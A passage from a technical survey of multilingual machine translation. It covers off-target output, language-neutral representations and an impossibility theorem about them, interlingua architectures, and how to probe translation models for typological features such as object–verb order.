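Dedicated translators still have the problem when all their training pairs include English. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) tested models with 41 languages in 1,640 directions, 80 of which were seen in training. It proposes a decoder-only translator that places extra tokens, called "registers", between the source sentence and the translation. There is one register for each source token, and each starts as a copy of the target-language tag. The registers attend to the source sentence, while the translation can attend only to the registers and its own earlier words. All information about the source therefore reaches the translation through vectors that carry the target language.

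In 12-layer models, this reduced the off-target rate to 4.65%. The paper compares that with 48.40% for an ordinary encoder-decoder, but the fairer comparison is with the 22.21% for a decoder-only model without registers. On unseen pairs, the decoder-only model scored 11.05 on a variant of BLEU with registers and 7.30 without them.

The same tests included an earlier method from *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which processes the source sentence in a separate first stage. This method raised the score to 8.62 but also raised the off-target rate to 27.18%, so a better average score doesn't guarantee fewer off-target translations.

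For large language models, researchers more often use the term "language confusion", which *OLA* (2026) relates to off-target translation. *Translation Heads* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model that select the output language, lists translation into the wrong language among the most common failures. *TransClean* (2026) found that how often this happens depends on the prompt.

Some of these failures look like the old shortcut. *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a LLaMA model fine-tuned for translation produced the wrong language 99.5% of the time on German→French, a direction it was not fine-tuned on. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) suggests that Llama 2 fine-tuned only on translation into English may learn that the task is to write English.

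Stap and Monz (2025), in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, measured how far broader training helps. They started from Tower, a model prepared for a limited set of languages, which was off-target 65% of the time on pairs of languages outside that set. Fine-tuning on 30 directions between six of the supported languages reduced this rate to 31%, although none of the tested pairs was included. Fine-tuning on all 132 directions reduced it to zero, but that training included the tested pairs, so they were no longer unseen. Tower had not been fine-tuned for the task at the start, so its high initial rate may reflect trouble following the request more than a shortcut.

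As with beam search, output in the right language is often among the model's top candidates. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching languages. A token in the wrong language was the most probable choice 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Blocking tokens from unwanted languages is therefore a practical remedy, at least where the languages use different scripts.

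A model can also learn a shortcut that produces the right language but the wrong meaning. In *NiuTrans.LMT*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same sentences in up to 60 languages, translating each to and from English and Chinese, so each English or Chinese sentence was the correct output for dozens of different inputs. Translation out of English and Chinese improved, but translation into them became fluent but unfaithful. The COMET score for translation from well-resourced languages into Chinese fell from 85.44 to 73.60, then rose to 86.55 when the team kept only 5% of the training examples into English and Chinese. The same problem appeared in Llama and Gemma models, and it got worse as the number of languages grew. The training data included all these directions, and a language-identification program would not have detected the errors.

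## Would a fully language-neutral representation translate better?

A fully language-neutral representation probably would not translate better. Making representations more alike across languages has often improved translation on unseen pairs, but there are theoretical and practical reasons to stop short of complete neutrality. The theoretical argument relies on an unusual definition of neutrality, so it is easy to misread.

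### An impossibility theorem

Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, proved that a language-neutral representation can make translation errors unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computing power. Their simplest case has two source languages, 0 and 1, and one target language. The decoder receives only the encoder's representation, not the source sentence.

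Let $\text{Err}_i$ be the share of sentences in language $i$ that the system translates incorrectly, and let $T_i$ be the distribution of the correct translations of language $i$'s text. The distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distributions of the two languages' representations are at most $\epsilon$ apart, then

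$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \geq d(T_0, T_1) - \epsilon$

Suppose a system translates Portuguese and Japanese into English. The Portuguese text is 70% politics and 30% football, the Japanese text is 30% politics and 70% football, and the two don't otherwise differ in content. Then $d(T_0, T_1)$ is 0.4. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the two languages' errors must sum to at least 0.3, so at least one is 0.15 or more.

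The proof compares the correct translations with $O_i$, the distribution of what the decoder actually writes for language $i$.

1. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot move them farther apart. This is the data-processing inequality. The decoder is such a function, so $d(O_0, O_1) \leq \epsilon$.
2. If the output differs from the correct translation for a share $\text{Err}_i$ of the sentences, the two distributions differ by at most that share, so $d(T_i, O_i) \leq \text{Err}_i$.
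3. By the triangle inequality, going from $T_0$ to $T_1$ directly is no longer than going through $O_0$ and $O_1$:

$d(T_0, T_1) \leq d(T_0, O_0) + d(O_0, O_1) + d(O_1, T_1) \leq \text{Err}_0 + \epsilon + \text{Err}_1$

Subtracting $\epsilon$ from both sides gives the theorem. In the example with $\epsilon = 0$, the decoder has to write about politics equally often for both languages. If it does so half the time, at least 20% of the translations from each language are wrong.

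For several target languages, Zhao and colleagues let the encoder use a separate region for each target and require neutrality only within each region. The error on the worst pair is then at least half the largest distance between target texts, minus $\epsilon/2$. Qu and colleagues found a similar arrangement of regions in real encoders.

### What counts as neutral, and what counts as an error

In this theorem, neutrality means that the two languages' representations have matching distributions. This doesn't require a sentence and its translation to have the same representation, as the usual meaning of "interlingua" does.

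A perfect interlingual encoder would give every sentence the same vector as its translation, and different vectors to different meanings. In the example, 70% of the Portuguese vectors would be about politics but only 30% of the Japanese ones. The distributions would be 0.4 apart, $\epsilon$ would be 0.4, and the bound would be zero, so the theorem is compatible with such an encoder. It does rule out error-free translation by an encoder that hides the difference in topics, because the encoder could only do that by giving some political sentences the same vectors as sentences about football.

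The bound also vanishes if the training text is multi-way parallel, because the correct translations then have the same distribution whatever the source language. Real training sets are rarely multi-way parallel. Zhao and colleagues point out that a well-resourced pair may cover many subjects while a poorly resourced one covers only news or product reviews.

The definition of an error is also strict, since any departure from a single correct translation counts. "El pulpo está durmiendo" would be wrong if the correct answer was "El pulpo duerme". If the translators of one corpus wrote "do not" and those of the other wrote "don't", the distance between the target texts could be large even though the unavoidable errors were harmless. An error of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that 15% of the translations are bad.

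Finally, the theorem assumes that everything the decoder receives is language-neutral. Zhao and colleagues note that the bound does not apply to a decoder that also has access to the source sentence. Many experiments align only one pooled vector per sentence, so the token vectors that the decoder uses can still differ between languages.

### When a few training pairs are enough

Zhao and colleagues also proved a positive result under much stronger assumptions. They assume that every sentence starts as a point in a common space of meanings, and that each language has a function that turns meanings into sentences, represented as vectors, and an inverse that recovers the meaning. The bound in their first theorem is then zero, because text in the target language has the same distribution whatever the source language.

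The system learns an encoder for each language and uses its inverse as the decoder. Picture the languages as points, with a line between any two that share training data. If the lines connect all the points and each pair has enough sentences, the system can translate between any two languages, including unseen pairs. For a path from language 1 to language $m$, with training errors $e_1, \ldots, e_{m-1}$ along the way, the theorem states that with high probability

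$\text{error}(1 \to m) \leq 2\rho^2 (e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_{m-1})$

where $\rho$ limits how much the encoders and decoders can stretch distances. Connecting the 202 language varieties of NLLB-200 takes 201 pairs, out of 20,301 possible ones. Short paths are better, so pairing every language with English is a good choice, since any two others are then only two steps apart.

The formula somewhat understates how large the error can get. Zhao and colleagues define the error as a squared distance, but in their proof they add the errors as if they were plain distances. Three equal errors in the same direction give three times the distance but nine times the squared distance. The squared error can therefore grow with the square of the path length, though the argument for short paths still holds.

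Real languages also don't fit the assumptions exactly. "You are tired" corresponds to several Portuguese sentences, so no function can recover which one was meant. Zhao and colleagues extend the theorem to encoders and decoders with a random element, which relaxes the requirement that each sentence have exactly one translation.

A more important assumption for real translation models is that each language's decoder reverses its encoder, so that encoding an English sentence and decoding it into English gives back the same sentence. Training on translation alone doesn't guarantee this.

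### Interlinguas built into the network

In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) gave each language its own encoder and decoder and put a shared module between them. The module produced 50 vectors for a sentence of any length, and the decoders received the source only through these vectors. When the team trained the network only on translation to and from English, French–Russian translation scored below 1 BLEU.

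Their explanation is that the German encoder, for example, fed only the English decoder, while the English encoder fed only the other decoders. No decoder received input from both, so nothing in training pushed the two encoders toward a shared representation. The team therefore also trained the network to reproduce sentences in the same language, which gave every decoder input from its own language's encoder. The network then averaged 23.0 BLEU on six unseen directions in UN documents, compared with 10.4 for a single shared encoder and decoder, 27.5 for pivot translation and 35.4 for direct training. The comparison scores come from another study, so some of the difference may be due to training details.

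Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the module's vectors for English Yelp reviews and applied it to French and German ones. It classified 91.1% of the French reviews and 89.2% of the German ones correctly. But 88.5% of the French reviews and 86.7% of the German ones were positive, so always guessing "positive" would have done nearly as well.

*Improving Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation on Language-specific Encoders-Decoders* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also used separate encoders and decoders, but made the encoders share their top six layers. In a test on four European languages, removing the sharing reduced the average on unseen pairs by 18.2 BLEU points, from 31.5 to 13.3, and French→Spanish by 21.7. The average on trained pairs fell by only 0.3, so testing only those pairs would not have revealed the problem.

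Shared layers were not enough by themselves. All four models in this table have them:

| Training tasks | Unseen pairs | Trained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.56 | 33.26 |
| Translation and reproducing sentences | 12.12 | 32.73 |
| Translation and restoring corrupted sentences | 30.58 | 33.29 |
| The same, with a reward for similar vectors | 30.88 | 33.37 |

The score was only 0.56, evidently because the decoders couldn't use vectors from encoders they hadn't been trained with. Off-target translation is probably not the cause, since each decoder had learned to produce only one language. Training the model to restore corrupted sentences fixed the problem almost completely, and explicitly rewarding similarity then added just 0.3 points. In the team's main experiment, the method scored 31.2 on unseen European pairs, compared with 29.9 for pivot translation. For Arabic, Russian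 and Chinese, it scored 32.0, compared with 34.2 for pivot translation.

A module with a fixed number of vectors is awkward because sentences vary in length. Mao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Variable-length Neural Interlingua Representations for Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, instead used as many vectors as the English version of the sentence has tokens. They compared this with a fixed-length module and an ordinary encoder-decoder:

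| | Unseen: OPUS | Unseen: IWSLT | Unseen: Europarl | Into English: OPUS | Into English: IWSLT | Into English: Europarl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.5 | 13.1 | 29.0 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| Fixed length | 18.2 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Variable length | 18.9 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| Pivot translation | 22.0 | 19.9 | 29.5 | – | – | – |

The variable-length module improved translation on unseen pairs but worsened translation into English on all three data sets. Mao and colleagues mainly blame the length predictor, which got the English length exactly right only about 20% of the time. But giving the model the correct length on OPUS raised the score from 34.0 to 35.2, recovering less than half of the loss. The rest may come from forcing everything through the shared module.

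### Rewarding similar vectors

One can also leave the architecture alone and change what training rewards. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, took a shared encoder-decoder for English, German and French and minimized

$\text{translation loss} + \lambda \, \Omega$

where $\Omega$ is an alignment loss and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They tried two versions, both on one pooled vector per sentence. In the first, a small network called a discriminator tries to tell English vectors from the others, and the encoder learns to fool it. This rewards matching distributions, the kind of neutrality in the impossibility theorem. The second rewards a high cosine between an English sentence and its translation, so it matches individual sentences.

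| | German→French | French→German |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 17.00 | 11.84 |
| With discriminator | 26.00 | 20.39 |
| With cosine loss | 25.85 | 20.18 |
| Pivot translation | 26.25 | 20.18 |
| Trained on artificial German–French pairs | 29.04 | 21.66 |

Both losses brought direct translation level with pivoting, and scores on the trained pairs hardly changed. The discriminator did no worse, although the theorem might lead one to expect it to. The encoder still had to satisfy the translation loss, and only the pooled vector had to look language-neutral.

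Much of the gain probably came from the model translating into the right language more often. Before alignment, only about 60% of the German→French output was in French. On the sentences it translated into the right language, the model trailed pivoting by just 0.5 BLEU in one direction and 2.7 in the other. On IWSLT17, where wrong-language output was already not a problem, the cosine loss raised the average on unseen pairs by only about one point, from 16.73 to 17.72.

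Alignment can also destroy information the decoder needs. Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019), in *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, tried to align separate encoders by penalizing the distance between their vectors, and also with a discriminator. Both times, all the sentences ended up in the same small region. The representation was neutral but useless to the decoder, which wrote text based only on its own previous words. The team avoided this by rewarding correlation instead, which requires the vectors to vary from sentence to sentence. The resulting system gained up to 2.8 BLEU on small data sets and lost about as much on larger ones.

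### Large language models

The newest work asks whether a shared representation arises without anyone imposing it. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, argue that large language models translate largely by reading a sentence into features shared between languages and writing from those features. If so, a score should depend on how well the model handles each language, with little left over for the particular pair. They fitted

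$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$

with one term for the source language $S$ and one for the target $T$. This accounted for 93% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's scores and 88% in Aya-23-8B's. It is weak evidence, though. Most of the variation was between target languages, and BLEU scores in different languages are not on the same scale to begin with.

Their experiment with Xhosa is more convincing. They fine-tuned models either on Xhosa–English translations or on ordinary text, 80% of it Xhosa, with no translations. Llama's score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with translations and to 24.81 without. TinyAya-3B's rose from 23.46 to 27.80 with translations and to 26.64 without. Brinton and colleagues don't claim that the models could have learned to translate without any parallel text in their original training, and they expect that the models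 also have translation mechanisms other than the shared features.

Parallel text may still make representations more alike. *From Unaligned to Aligned*, a 2025 study of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, found that training on multi-way parallel text gave higher SVCCA scores than training on unaligned text. The parallel text also gave better translation between English and languages left out of that training.

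On tasks other than translation, more alignment can help in some cases and hurt in others. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four alignment methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in six languages. Training the model to give translations similar middle-layer vectors raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 2.3 points. But all four methods reduced accuracy on questions whose answer depends on the local culture. For example, the right answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on where the person asking lives, and the language of the question is a clue.

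Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that closer vectors did not reliably predict better results in XLM-R, an encoder rather than a translation model. Aligning sentences raised accuracy on a sentence-classification task by 10 to 15 points when they trained only a final layer, but the benefit disappeared when they trained the whole network.

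### How much neutrality should an auditor expect?

An auditor should expect a good translation model's representations to be partly language-neutral. The vectors for translations of the same sentence should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated sentences, at least when the model is translating them into the same language. It's normal for the source language to remain detectable, and for the vectors to depend on the target language if the encoder receives a target-language tag.

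Distant languages may also stay farther apart. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that languages in LLaMA3-8B converged towards English in the middle layers, but Japanese and Korean did not converge fully. Incomplete convergence alone is not a defect. A better reason to suspect one would be that the model translates an unseen pair worse directly than through a pivot language.

If a representation seems to contain no trace of which language a sentence is in, the auditor should check whether unrelated sentences have become just as similar as translations. In Escolano and colleagues' failed models, the average similarity between translations would have looked excellent, but translation retrieval would have exposed the collapse.

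## What can typological databases test?

If a good translation model's vectors normally retain some trace of the source language, that trace could reflect grammar, or only vocabulary, script or language family. Typological databases help distinguish these possibilities because they record structural properties of languages, such as whether the object comes before or after the verb. The word lists that Mathewson compared with NLLB-200's vectors record only vocabulary. If a classifier can predict the order of object and verb from a model's vectors, even for languages unrelated to those it was trained on, the vectors probably reflect word order or something closely tied to it.

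### WALS, Grambank and URIEL

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) appeared as a book in 2005 and online in 2008. Its 55 credited authors took the data from reference grammars and other descriptions (WALS Online, 2013). *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) counts 192 features and 2,660 languages in WALS. Each feature has a fixed set of values. For feature 83A, *Order of Object and Verb*, Dryer lists 712 languages as object–verb, 705 as verb–object and 101 as having no dominant order. Few languages have values for most features, and Skirgård et al. (2023) put the share of missing values at 84%.

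Skirgård and colleagues built Grambank partly to fix this. It covers 195 grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties. According to its website, these varieties come from 215 families. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) found that 24% of Grambank's values were undefined. Dropping every feature and language with more than a quarter of its values missing reduced that share to 4%.

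URIEL draws on WALS and other sources to represent each language as a vector of zeros and ones, which researchers look up with lang2vec. This format is convenient but risky, because a vector looks complete even if no one has described the language. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai et al., 2024) found no typological data for 31% of URIEL's languages. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton et al., 2024) reports that lang2vec used undocumented default values for those languages when it computed distances.

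Khan and colleagues revised the database, adding Grambank and four other sources, and the typological distance between Serbian and Croatian fell from 0.90 to 0.00. In Kudugunta and colleagues' translator, the two languages' vectors overlapped. Someone who had compared those vectors with the old distances would have blamed the translator for an error in the database.

| | WALS | Grambank | URIEL+ |
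|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 192 | 195 | 800 yes/no features |
| Languages | 2,660 | 2,467 varieties | 4,366 with typological data |
| Missing values | 84% | 24% | 87% |

URIEL+ can fill the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from known ones. Khan and colleagues hid 20% of the known values and tried to recover them. The best method, SoftImpute, was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for filling in averages. However, it recovered only 73% of the properties that languages actually had. It would probably do worse on the real gaps, which cluster in poorly described languages.

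Imputed values are unsuitable as the correct answers in an audit. If a program fills in a language's missing value from similar languages, a model whose vectors capture only similarity between languages will appear to encode the language's grammar. The audit can be even more circular if a neural translation model supplied the values. *Less is More* (2025) mentions earlier work that predicted missing URIEL values this way.

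### From an entry to a probe

Dryer defines the feature as the dominant order of the verb and an object that is not a pronoun. Excluding pronouns matters in Spanish, where the object follows the verb in "Veo el pulpo" ("I see the octopus") but precedes it in "Lo veo" ("I see it"). Turkish puts the object first, as in "Mehmed-i gördüm" ("I saw Mehmet").

To turn this into a test, a linguist takes the same sentences in many languages, runs them through the encoder and averages all the token vectors at one layer. The result is a single vector $x_\ell$ for each language $\ell$. The probe, a small separate model, can be a logistic regression:

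$P(\text{verb–object} \mid \ell) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_\ell + b)}}$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using languages whose order is known. The linguist then checks the probe's predictions for languages left out of training.

A linear probe trained on 1,024-coordinate representations of 200 languages can fit almost any assignment of labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on those languages does not show that the representations encode typological features.

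### Counting languages, then families

A thousand sentences in each of 40 languages give 40,000 vectors but only 40 data points about grammar, because all the sentences in a language have the same label. If Turkish sentences appear in both training and testing, the probe can predict their label just by recognising Turkish. More sentences make each language's average more precise but don't add evidence about grammar. *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?* (2020) therefore tested its probes for 25 WALS features on languages not used to train them, though it still treated each sentence as a data point.

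Even 40 languages may not be 40 independent cases. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian inherited much of their grammar and vocabulary from Latin, so a probe trained on two of them can get the third right by detecting that it is similar. If ten test languages are independent, a probe that guesses by coin flip has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. But if the ten come from two families, and the languages in each family share a word order and a region of the vector space, the probe is effectively making two guesses and has a 25% chance of getting both right.

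One therefore has to remove the test language's whole family from training. *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2023) also removed languages from the same large geographical area and languages that may have had long-distance contact with the test language, because languages in contact borrow from each other.

They found that this was still not enough. If two big families happen to have similar vectors and the same word order, training on the many languages of one gives the right answers for the other. So they drew one test language from each family and, for each test language, one training language from every unrelated family. They repeated the draw 401 times and skipped any feature with values for fewer than 50 families.

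### Typology and translation models in 2020

Oncevay, Haddow and Birch (2020), in *Bridging Linguistic Typology and Multilingual Machine Translation with Multi-View Language Representations*, tried to combine the two kinds of knowledge. They took the vectors that translators into English had learned for their source-language tags, and used SVCCA to merge them with URIEL's syntax vectors. Then they trained a classifier for each syntactic feature, leaving out either one language or one whole family. The table gives average accuracy:

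| Translator's training text | One language left out: tag vectors | One language left out: merged | One family left out: tag vectors | One family left out: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 72.8% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| TED talks, 23 languages | 81.3% | 84.8% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| TED talks, 53 languages | 78.0% | 85.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |

For the 23 languages, merging raised scores by 3.5 points when related languages remained in training, but by only 0.2 when they didn't. The gain shrank less with 53 languages. But merging used URIEL's syntax vectors, with missing values filled in from similar languages, so the merged scores can't show what the translation model had learned on its own.

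The scores for the tag vectors alone are also hard to interpret, because many features have one very common value. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) reports that, for this reason, always guessing the most frequent value is difficult to beat on Grambank. An accuracy of 72% could be good or poor, depending on how accurate such guessing is.

Oncevay and colleagues also rebuilt a family tree of 17 Indo-European languages from the vectors. The best merged version needed 10 corrections, compared with 30 for URIEL's syntax vectors alone. This result is useful for choosing related languages to train together, but it concerns ancestry rather than any particular rule of grammar.

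Östling and Kurfalı later tested the same Bible vectors under their stricter procedure. They also tested averaged internal states from the same translator and tag vectors from two translators of their own. None of these predicted any of the features they examined well. Their measure was F1, which for one answer, say "verb–object", is

$F_1 = \dfrac{2c}{2c + f + m}$

where $c$ counts the correct uses of that answer, $f$ the false ones and $m$ the cases where the probe missed it. They averaged this over both answers. None of the translation vectors reached 0.7.

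One model did far better, scoring 0.896 on the order of object and verb. It predicted the next word from word vectors already aligned across languages, so the vocabulary gave few clues to the language, and the learned language vector had to supply the word order. A model that translates into English has less need to store word order in a language tag, because the source sentence shows it. The models tested were small LSTMs that predate current translation models, and most of the vectors were learned tags, so the failure doesn't settle what NLLB-200's encoder represents.

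### What a probe can find besides grammar

A control with shuffled labels shows how well the probe does when there is nothing to find. One randomly reassigns the word-order labels, retrains the probe and repeats this many times. The shuffling has to be between families, because scattering different labels among the Romance languages would also destroy the resemblance that made the original task easy, leaving the control too weak.

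Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, express the difference as selectivity:

$S = \dfrac{\text{accuracy with real labels} - \text{accuracy with shuffled labels}}{\text{accuracy with shuffled labels}}$

Researchers trained a probe on Glot500-m, an encoder for 511 languages, to distinguish yes/no questions from questions like "Who left?". For comparison, they trained simple classifiers on weighted counts of word pieces. In Arabic, which has an explicit particle for yes/no questions, the simple classifier was right 97.4% of the time and the probe 85.7%. In Japanese, which marks the distinction less explicitly, the probe was right 82.6% of the time and the simple classifier 64.1%. Without this comparison, the Arabic probe result would have looked like evidence of grammatical knowledge.

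Script needs a baseline too. Urdu and Uyghur belong to different families, but both use Arabic letters and put the object before the verb, so script can still help predict word order when a family is held out. URIEL+ contains no information about scripts, so the linguist has to add it. A second baseline can predict each language's word order from the languages with which it shares the most word pieces. Östling and Kurfalı used vectors based only on similar vocabulary. These vectors predicted word order much better when related languages were left in training than under the strict procedure. Even under the strict procedure, they slightly exceeded the shuffled-label range in two cases, so beating shuffled labels is not quite sufficient on its own.

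A probe can also learn a different grammatical feature from the intended one. Östling and Kurfalı trained models only on isolated word forms, yet probes predicted the order of object and verb from the models' vectors with an F1 of about 0.7. The probes had learned whether a language prefers prefixes or suffixes, which correlates with object and verb order. Similarly, a probe trained on the order of relative clause and noun scored 0.648 on that feature but 0.881 on whether a language has prepositions or postpositions.

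If a probe passes all these checks, the information is in the vectors, but the model may not use it. The decoder could use a separate copy of the information, or not use it at all. Testing whether the model uses the information that the probe reads requires changing the vectors and checking whether the output changes.

### Script and grammar in four language models

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) combined probes with such interventions on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These are general-purpose language models without a separate encoder, so the results may not apply to dedicated translation models.

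The team looked for units that respond mainly to one language or a few. A unit was either a single neuron in a feed-forward step or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned features. For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these frequencies to shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, and computed the entropy

$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$

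A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of zero, and one equally active in 11 languages has an entropy of 2.4. Sufficiently active neurons counted as language-associated if their entropy was in the lowest 1%.

Next, the team converted the same sentences to Latin letters and repeated the selection. They compared the sets of selected units by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was typically below 0.3 between native and romanised text, and near zero between romanised text and English. Romanised Hindi therefore activated mostly different units from both native-script Hindi and English. Removing accents from the romanised text also changed many of the units.

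When the team shuffled the words of each sentence instead, most of the units stayed the same. The figures are easier to picture for two sets of 100 units each:

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Units in common, if each set has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Native and romanised, Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.11 | 20 |
| Native and romanised, Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | 40 |
| Original and shuffled word order | about 0.60 | 75 |

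Verma and colleagues call the native and romanised sets nearly disjoint, which is fair for the smaller Llama but rather strong for the larger one. Two random sets of 1% of the neurons each would have an overlap of only 0.005.

The selection method may exaggerate the effect of script. A unit's entropy depends on all the languages in the comparison, and the team romanised all the non-Latin ones together. A neuron that responds to Devanagari letters stands out when the texts are in several scripts, but it has nothing to respond to when they are all in Latin letters. The method also selects units that distinguish languages, so it would tend to miss any that represent meaning in all of them. The results therefore don't show that the model's whole representation of a Hindi sentence changes with the script.

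Perhaps the models simply understood romanised text poorly. To check, the team had them translate it into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference using a language model's vectors:

| Source | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
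| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Poor understanding can't be the main explanation for Russian, but it may well be for Japanese. Automatic romanisation also removes distinctions that the Japanese and Chinese characters make, so the romanised text doesn't contain quite the same information as the original.

The probing results are more tentative. The team tried to predict lang2vec features from a single number, each unit's average activity in a language, and tested the predictions on held-out languages. Language family could be predicted from early layers, but sound-system features in Llama-3.2-1B could be predicted mainly from the deepest ones. Overall, typological features became easier to predict in deeper layers, and the signal was strongest in units shared by native-script and romanised text.

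However, Verma and colleagues split the data by language rather than by family, and describe no control with shuffled labels. They also reported the best scores among many units, which favours chance matches. With 15 languages, the best of 1,000 columns of random numbers would typically correlate with a feature at more than 0.7. Testing on held-out languages makes chance matches rarer but doesn't eliminate them if one chooses the best unit after testing. The increase with depth may be real, but the scores don't show that the units encode grammar independently of ancestry.

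The interventions illustrate that typology can be readable from neurons the model relies on little. The team replaced the activity of selected neurons during Hindi text with their average activity during English text, and the reverse. They measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives the text a lower probability. In Llama-3.2-1B, typology was most readable from the neurons common to both scripts, but replacing their activity changed perplexity by only about 5%. Replacing the activity of neurons specific to native-script Hindi cut perplexity by 69%, apparently because the model switched to English, which is easier for it to predict. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activity of the neurons specific to native-script Hindi made perplexity almost eight times as high.

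The pattern was not universal. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the neurons common to both scripts more than doubled perplexity for Hindi. Switching off neurons unaffected by word shuffling raised Hindi perplexity 2.8-fold in the smaller Llama and 4.3-fold in the larger one, with Latin letters appearing inside Hindi words. English perplexity fell slightly in the larger model. The paper concludes that units unaffected by such changes are the most important for generation, but whether this holds depends on the model, the language and the change.

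To repeat the work on NLLB-200, the linguist would romanise the source sentences, keep the source-language tag unchanged, and compare the encoder's neurons and its full vectors. The linguist should also measure how much translation quality falls, separately for trained and unseen pairs. The decoder needs its own test because it has to produce the target script. The outcome is hard to guess, since Serbian and Croatian converged in Kudugunta and colleagues' translator despite their different scripts. Mathewson also suggests examining NLLB-200's individual neurons next.

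### One test, from entry to verdict

To test whether a translation model's encoder represents the order of verb and object in a form shared by unrelated languages, a linguist can start with WALS feature 83A, exclude languages with no dominant order, and use only recorded values. Using WALS directly is better than using URIEL's yes/no version, which lists German as having both orders. Östling and Kurfalı also found that URIEL wrongly lists Serbian as having postpositions, while WALS correctly lists prepositions.

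The order of object and verb is a less ideal feature than its almost equal counts in WALS suggest, because the two orders are less balanced when each language family has equal weight. With that weighting, about 65% of families in Östling and Kurfalı's data put the object first. Always answering "object–verb" would therefore be right about 65% of the time, though its average F1 would be only 0.39.

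The next decision is which model to test. NLLB-200's languages come from only about twenty families, far fewer than Östling and Kurfalı's minimum of 50. The number of families matters, since when they switched to a set of labels that covered more languages, the average number of training families rose from 61 to 101 and their score for the order of numeral and noun rose from 0.684 to 0.763. OMT-NLLB, which translates from 1,600 languages, would be a better candidate if the same text is available in enough of them.

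Before looking at any results, the linguist chooses one layer, averages the vectors for each language and fixes a pass mark, say an F1 of 0.8. Testing follows the one-language-per-family procedure, with relatives, neighbours and contact languages removed from training. The same procedure then runs with shuffled labels, with script alone and with word-piece overlap alone. The possible outcomes are:

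| Result on held-out families | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No better than shuffled labels | Claim refuted for this layer and a linear probe, if the test was sensitive enough |
| Better than shuffled labels, but no better than script or word-piece overlap | No evidence of grammar |
| Better than all baselines, but the predictions match prepositions and postpositions more closely | Evidence for a different or related feature |
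| F1 of at least 0.8, better than all baselines, and closest to verb–object order | Claim supported, but use by the decoder still unknown |

A score between the baselines and the pass mark would leave the question open.

To check sensitivity, the linguist can run the same probe on the same languages, using the vectors Östling and Kurfalı released from their successful word-prediction model. If the probe finds word order in those vectors but not in the translator's, the sample was large enough for the negative result to be informative. If it finds word order in neither, the sample probably included too few language families.

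Researchers should examine a probe's individual errors before judging it. Östling and Kurfalı investigated cases where the database disagreed with both their probe and a count of word orders in the text, and found that these languages had flexible order. In Purépecha, spoken in Mexico, for example, short objects tend to precede the verb and long ones to follow it. If a probe predicts either order for such a language, the prediction should not count as a clear failure.

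If the translator's vectors score 0.5, the same as with shuffled labels, and the word-prediction vectors score 0.85 on the same languages, that would refute the claim for the chosen layer. The translator could still get word order right, because it could have learned the order separately for each language without any common code for it.

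## Which parallel sentences make a fair test?

No public collection of parallel sentences is fair for every comparison. BOUQuET, which linguists wrote in languages other than English, is the best starting point for comparing representations. Testing whether a model passes through English on an unseen pair requires new sentences built around a distinction that English doesn't make.

### Why the content has to match

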